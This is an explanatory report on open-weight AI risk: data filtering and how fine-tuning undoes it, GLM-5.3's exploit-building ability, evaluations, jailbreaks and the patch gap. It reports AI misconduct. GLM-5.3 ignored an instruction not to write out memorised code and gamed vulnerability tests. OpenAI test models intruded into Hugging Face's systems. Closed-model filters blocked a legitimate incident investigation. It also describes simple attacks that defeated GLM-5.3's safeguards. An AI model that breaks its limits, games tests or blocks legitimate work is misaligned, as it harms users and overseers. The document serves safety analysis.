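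*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of 10,000 steps takes only about 10 hours on an H200 chip and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the training material to be the greater obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous text would take more expertise to assemble. But nobody knows how much of this text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

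### Missing facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use facts it didn't learn in training if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web.

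Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract and made it more resistant to several other attacks. Every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many technical papers, which is where a novice most needs help. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, and suggest the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large models. If it is true, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker.

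The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the target documents with errors and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. The false documents gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

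### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers of biological models have a simpler filtering problem, because their data consists of labelled genetic sequences. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the model was initially poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

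In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether that ability would stay missing. They fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on viral genomes for about 29 hours on one H100. The average correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is still weak, but it approached the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data had included such viruses. Some of the relevant information was also present in Evo 2's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the exclusion had not removed it completely.

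Fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses helped it model their close relatives much more than distant ones. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, using other species in the same genus, it could model a withheld species about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data. When the researchers withheld a whole genus, a much longer run brought only partial improvement in one case and no significant improvement in the other.

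*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* also reported that fine-tuning on the excluded viral genomes improved some of Evo 2's abilities. But no version of Evo 2 pretrained on those genomes exists for comparison, so neither study could show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had recovered.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in the style of ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the researchers' price of $4 per chip-hour, full recovery cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for one with 650 million, and $47–79 for one with 3 billion.

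The largest of these models is small, so the researchers think cost could become a serious obstacle for much bigger ones. Their estimates leave out the work of finding suitable data, which is mostly public for proteins. Like Wei and colleagues, they found that a model needs data from the right group of viruses, so restricting access to such data might protect people better than filtering does. Restrictions would help only with data that is not already widely available.

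GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filters like Evo 2's slow or deter attackers but do not block them. It adds that AI agents can now help with the engineering. The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that fine-tuning a model has so far required some expertise, but that if a capable agent can do the work, the attacker's main remaining barrier is cost.

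### Whether filtering works better on larger models

The 2026 experiments used smaller models than Deep Ignorance did, but several covered a range of sizes to look for a trend. In those experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because larger unfiltered models gain more from the material that filtering removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

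*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. This keeps the useful parts of a text that mentions a forbidden subject only in passing. The filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

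A large gap is not necessarily expensive to close, however. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text would bring different models back to an unfiltered model's accuracy at predicting such text. They also tested a method of their own, which combines filtering with active suppression. An ordinary training step moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the error on permitted text:

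θ ← θ − η∇L(permitted text)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that raises the error on medical text:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

The number c sets how strong the suppression is, and was 5 in most of their models. The suppression runs throughout the first stage of training, so the model develops its other abilities at the same time.

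| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to match the unfiltered model, as measured by Glarou and Jaggi.*

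Token filtering roughly doubled the effort needed to recover the knowledge at the largest model size, far less than the factor of 7,000. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, added little to filtering at any size. Suppression raised the effort about 20-fold at the largest size, and its effect grew with model size. It did little damage to general ability but made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

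Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's training text. The figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about it. After the suppressed models caught up on prediction, they still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone.

The studies found different results on whether filtering alone becomes harder to undo as models get larger. The number of tokens needed to undo it fell slightly with size in Glarou and Jaggi's models but rose in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. Neither set of models is large enough to settle the question for GLM-5 or Kimi K3.

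### Open problems

AISI's technical staff think that curating training data and auditing models with full access to their weights are two of the most important safeguards for open models. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release.

Open questions about filtering include whether it works across languages, images and video, and whether a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents. The details of the filtering matter, since halving some of the biology data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had no visible effect. Developers usually don't disclose enough about their filters for outsiders to work out why one succeeded and another failed.

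Tests of tamper resistance are also incomplete. Researchers mostly test safeguards against fine-tuning. Merging and compression can weaken safeguards too, but defenders have not studied these thoroughly. Because there is no standard set of attacks, results from different papers are hard to compare.

Some of the problems concern release itself. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, to watch how people use the model before publishing the rest. This slows the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current techniques can handle only tens of millions of weights.

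Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claim to have filtered its data. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that training excluded certain material without revealing the rest, but producing one for a model with billions of weights would currently take far too much computation.

Few developers have reported using existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular language-model families released in 2025. Six described some selection of training data for safety, though not always in the first stage of training, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned neither. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI, calls data filtering one of the strongest defences available for an open release.

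Commercial pressure may work against data filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power and a limited supply of text, models perform best when trained on unfiltered data. The study concerned low-quality text, not dangerous text, but it suggests that a developer short of data would have some reason to keep everything.

### Filtering and hacking

Filtering has worked best at keeping factual knowledge out of models. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request, by contrast, takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples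 of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Hacking falls between the two. The details of a specific flaw in a program are facts, and a developer could leave published attack code and accounts of past break-ins out of the training data. But finding a new flaw requires reading code closely and working out how it behaves on unexpected input, which programmers also do when they look for bugs. Defenders need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unresolved questions.

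The successful biology filters removed most of a subject, including much harmless text. An equivalent filter for hacking would remove much of what a model learns about software security and possibly about programming, one of the main uses of these models. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression of medical knowledge also harmed knowledge of biology, and hacking is probably even closer to programming than medicine is to biology.

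Filtering the first stage of training would also leave later stages unchanged. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks probably teaches much of what an attacker needs, even without any text about attacks. Developers are also working to correct the general weaknesses that limited the retrained gpt-oss at hacking, such as mishandling tools, to make their models better at ordinary work.

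## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that had become much better at hacking without any change to the first stage of its training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. KrASIA reported that until then, only selected partners and verified users could access the most sensitive hacking functions.

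Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. It published a register of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also offered to scan other projects' code. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

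Z.ai released the weights at the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that they are under the permissive MIT licence and that there are 320 billion of them. That number is evidently a mistake, since Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up about 753 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires six of NVIDIA's H200 chips. That is too much for a home computer, but renting six chips at $4 an hour each costs $24 an hour. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 quantized copies and 3 fine-tunes.

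### The same base model, two months later

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Z.ai credits every improvement to post-training and measured the improvements in its own tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into an attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
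| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Build a working attack | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 293 of 869 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Do ordinary work on a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

*Z.ai's figures. The last column gives the highest score among the closed models in Z.ai's comparison.*

Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to get better at finding flaws, by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. The biggest gains were in exploiting flaws, which may be what surprised Z.ai. The model also became much better at ordinary command-line work, which fits the suspicion that programming and hacking skills are hard to separate.

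GLM-5.3's narrow win on CyberGym means little. In each task, the model is given a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this is not the same as discovering a flaw. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, which gives a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points, more than GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7. The two exploit tests separate the models much better, and the best closed models were still well ahead on both.

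ExploitGym also favours faster models. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 could therefore write only about a third as much before time ran out, which may explain some of GLM-5.3's lead over it.

The shared base makes it hard to judge a model's risk when it is released. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That was a reasonable description of the model people had downloaded, but five weeks later Z.ai announced a model built on the same base that scored more than twice as high at building exploits.

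Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have trained them further in the same way, but few could have done so in practice, because the download doesn't include Z.ai's practice environments and reinforcement learning on a model this size takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI had tried to anticipate such improvements when it retrained gpt-oss, but its specialised training on a fairly small set of contest puzzles hardly raised the model's hacking scores. Z.ai's gain suggests that a worst-case test can be falsely reassuring if the simulated attacker trains the model too little. A developer can partly allow for this by leaving a wide margin below any danger threshold.

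### Building exploits from known flaws

Much of the outside testing used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It tests how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. It contains 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must write the most powerful exploit it can. A program then runs the exploit and checks for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code and crashing it to arbitrary code execution, which means making V8 run any code the attacker chooses.

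Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 twice because the first run gave a misleadingly low score. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in that run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not score on them regardless of what it had built. The institute changed three settings that affected how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, then ran both models again. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 in the second run, and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

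GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, but the institute had not rerun it with the new settings, so comparing it with GLM-5.3 is less reliable than comparing the two GLM models. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 at GLM-5.3's usual prices, or about $97 for each exploit that achieved arbitrary code execution.

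CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The three sets of ExploitBench results are fairly close.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24% | 54% |
| CAISI | 21% | about 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 52% |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 the highest score, probably because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. All three testers found that the score had more than doubled since GLM-5.2.

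On 29 September Anthropic published a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had 410 attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. Both failed more than 85% of the time, but an attacker working on a private copy of a program can try again.

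Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. It has also accused other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. However, the government results support the same conclusion, and Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a free model had come to matching one it was withholding.

None of these results shows that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, but a real browser runs it inside a sandbox, which limits what a compromised part can do. An attacker would also have to escape the sandbox to take over the computer. The flaws were also already known, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them or even finished exploits.

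Researchers at the AI security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and looked for signs of memorisation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model used code it had reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can presumably spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This wouldn't work on a flaw that nobody has discovered, because the remembered version contains it too.

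Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 outscored other models. But it means that tests based on public code can overstate any model's ability to discover flaws. In a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Ignoring such restrictions is also a problem for defenders, who may want to give the model access to their own systems.

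### Attacking a whole network

Breaking into an organisation usually takes many steps, and a model that can write one good exploit may still fail to complete them all. Britain's AISI tests this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

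AISI ran each model ten times on simulated networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Opus 4.5. AISI used only a small number of networks, so it treats the comparison as weaker evidence than its tests of separate hacking skills. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just the ability to keep to a long plan.

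According to a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the attack on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a similar test, with 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once. It moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is a generous standard, because it doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds once in many attempts from one that succeeds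 every time.

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the target exists. In a company with a competent security team, an attacker who set off alarms would risk losing access long before step 32. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone had directed it to and given it a way in. Many real organisations have networks like that. Their conclusion does not cover a skilled person who uses the model for the hard parts and makes the risky decisions personally.

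### Refusals

GLM-5.2 refused some hacking requests, depending mostly on how they were worded. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added published prompts designed to bypass refusals. It never refused ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which did not mention a malicious purpose. A criminal could therefore get help by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.3 likewise refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

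Anthropic tested how easily GLM-5.3's safeguards could be bypassed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of the same attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because Anthropic can add filters around a model it hosts. But a real attacker also chooses between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, and can remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether.

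### Measuring the gap in hacking ability

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking range from four to seven months, depending on the test and the model.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of separate skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
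| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's 70 tests of separate skills cover areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI classed 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 8 as expert work, and the rest as in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 lagged by about the same amount at every level of difficulty. AISI thinks its set-up may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

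Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3, but this doesn't necessarily mean that open models are falling further behind, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The best closed models also improve in jumps, so any lag measured in months is unstable. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model that falls just short of the April models is compared with those from February or earlier, so a slightly better score would cut its lag by two months.

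On exploit-building alone, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. When AISI published its results for GLM-5.2, it warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps, and GLM-5.3 has largely repeated them for this one skill.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar help from an open one. Mythos Preview gave defenders such a period, and Fasano and colleagues write that its selected users had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, this time helps only organisations that had access to the closed model or installed the repairs its users produced.

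### What two weeks could achieve

For two weeks, Z.ai's partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws while most attackers could not. The public also knew the weights were coming, and Z.ai could still have changed its mind. The delay was a real concession for a company releasing a free model in a competitive market.

But repairs take longer than two weeks. On 18 August, according to noze, 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register were still under embargo, with their details kept secret to give the software's maintainers time to fix them. The other 53 were public, and the weights were due in about ten days. Finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily help, because people still have to check them. In the CyberGym paper, which noze cites, manual review of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 previously unknown flaws.

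Users then have to install each repair, which can take much longer. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, speaking about open models generally, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A short delay therefore helps large companies with their own security teams much more than it helps hospitals.

Two weeks was also too short for a thorough outside evaluation. CAISI had taken 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and it published its findings on GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the weights came out. A rushed evaluation can be misleading, since the Japanese institute's first result showed GLM-5.3 to be worse at building exploits than its predecessor. An evaluator with time for only one run would have reported that, and Z.ai could have cited it as a reason to release the model.

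The delay also could not produce safeguards that would survive release, because nobody yet knows how to make them. Any safeguards Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks did little to stop Anthropic's simple attacks a month later. Restrictions such as the trusted-access programme work on Z.ai's own service, but they became largely irrelevant to attackers once anyone could download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their registration requirements for the models most capable of hacking.

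Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and never made clear what finding would have led it to extend the delay or cancel the release. Waiting until outside testers had finished and maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws in the register would probably have taken months. This would have protected more people, but the benefit would have shrunk over time because Z.ai's competitors were working on their own open models.

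## After GLM-5.3: attackers, defenders and the evidence of harm

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company, discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company used the predecessor of GLM-5.3 to help investigate, about six weeks before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had caused the intrusion.

### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

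The log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had AI agents read the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days.

The security team had first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The developers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, which would have been an advantage even if the filters had allowed the requests.

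Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, skills that attackers can also use.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In its own disclosure, the company made the narrower recommendation that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

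Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. That argument has weakened somewhat since July, because Meta and Amazon have released stronger American open-weight models.

### Vetted access as an alternative

Defenders could also get what they need through wider access to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that when reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model was a concern, he did not answer directly but said that putting AI tools in defenders' hands was very important. OpenAI already offered its strongest hacking capabilities to defenders it trusted. *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in September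 the company was preparing to extend access to operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's equivalent, Project Glasswing, gave about 150 organisations access to Mythos models. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East writes that Hugging Face fit neither of its categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme. Yadav objects that this does not help the next victim, since nobody can list in advance everyone who will need help. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, for example, would have to rely on publicly available tools.

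Vetted access works best for finding flaws in widely used software. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, the fix benefits everyone who installs it, vetted or not. Vetted access is less suited to emergencies, when a victim needs help within hours and may not have been vetted. A provider could approve victims faster, but they would still have to send the provider sensitive data.

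An open model avoids both problems, but only for an organisation with the hardware to run one as large as GLM-5.2. On 20 August Delangue (2026) agreed with Brockman that defenders needed far more capability, and wanted them to get it through both closed services and open models.

### The patch gap

Repairing software is a race in four stages, and a model that anyone can download helps both sides.

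| Stage | What happens | Help for defenders | Help for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a flaw | Checking their own code | Searching the same code in private |
| Disclosure | The finder tells the maintainers, usually in confidence | Confirming the flaw and judging its severity | Little, unless details leak |
| Fix | The maintainers correct the code and publish it | Writing and testing the repair | Working out the flaw from the correction |
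| Installation | Users update their software | Adapting the repair to older versions | Attacking those who have not updated |

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Open-source projects are particularly exposed because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, which makes them harder for people to spot.

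In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could identify and exploit security flaws from Firefox's public fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model had up to 48 hours per version and only the information that was public when that version came out. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as they opened it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Epoch AI's full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), puts the cost at about $1,000 per version.

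That figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A first-time attacker might therefore spend much more than $1,000, though criminals have less need to keep their tests offline. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent around another $100,000. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

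To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed a published fix and also a second flaw, which was not public, to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The experiment also helped defenders, and future attacks of this kind should be harder.

The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work. They described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

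Closed models exploited the patch gap before GLM-5.3 did. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3 succeeded on six out of six Firefox versions, but this does not show that it is better at attacking Firefox, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes pending for a version. With GLM-5.3, attackers could exploit the patch gap without special access or a closed model with its safeguards switched off.

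Epoch AI recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Even so, if fixes became public evenly through the week and each went into the next update, five out of seven would be public for more than two days before users could install them. Keeping fixes private would close much of this gap, but would also give outside contributors less chance to review the code.

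The last stage can be just as dangerous. Attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, about two days after GitLab patched it on 17 August, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. Z.ai had not yet released GLM-5.3's weights at that point.

The patch gap also complicates the case for giving defenders a head start with closed models. Each published patch gives attackers a clue that they can now use an open model to exploit. Finding more vulnerabilities therefore helps users who update quickly but may temporarily endanger those who do not. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

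### Warnings and predictions

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some people predicted severe harm if criminals got such a model. Lambert later collected several of their statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it "would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected chaos. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

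On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model expected at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post did not name the model but linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

Ten days later OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories published an open letter. They predicted that AI-assisted attacks would become more advanced and harder to stop within months, according to Cirrone's *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that hospitals were among the organisations that could soon be at risk.

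On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. They acknowledged that defenders could benefit too, and they did not forecast how many attacks would follow.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that the threat might be smaller than the alarm implied. It cited government tests in which Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Those tests predated GLM-5.3, which has since achieved that outcome on some of the tasks.

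Lambert made the strongest case against the warnings on 6 October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month. Lambert argued that the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become open-weight in April. Lambert expected that such a release would have caused more incidents and accelerated existing trends, but not created a new order of harm. Ariel Blanco's post *GLM-5.3* also reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October.

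One weakness in the argument about April is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other closed models to find flaws. An open release of Mythos in April would have given attackers the same capability before defenders had done this work. Little visible harm in September is therefore some evidence about the effects of releasing GLM-5.3, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April.

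Lambert also wrote that opponents of open weights had made a falsifiable prediction of harm on an unprecedented scale. That fairly describes Wiblin's statement, but the other two are harder to test because neither Brockman nor Anthropic specified how much worse attacks would have to get.

### Black October

About two weeks after Lambert's claim, a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures began. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #84*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that some security experts called the month "Black October", and that AI played a significant part in many of the incidents, both in finding flaws and in helping hackers exploit them.

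The biggest disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. An attacker could use a flaw in PHP to take control of the computer that runs a website. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, identified two critical flaws. One had been in the code for 14 years, and somebody had noticed it in 2024, but nobody had considered it significant.

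The PHP Foundation announced in advance that it would release fixes on 21 October, so that websites could prepare. The secrecy around the fix ended more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc had decided to ship fixed versions ahead of schedule, and later apologised for the extra stress this caused the maintainers. His team had independently found one of the reported problems by telling a frontier model little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

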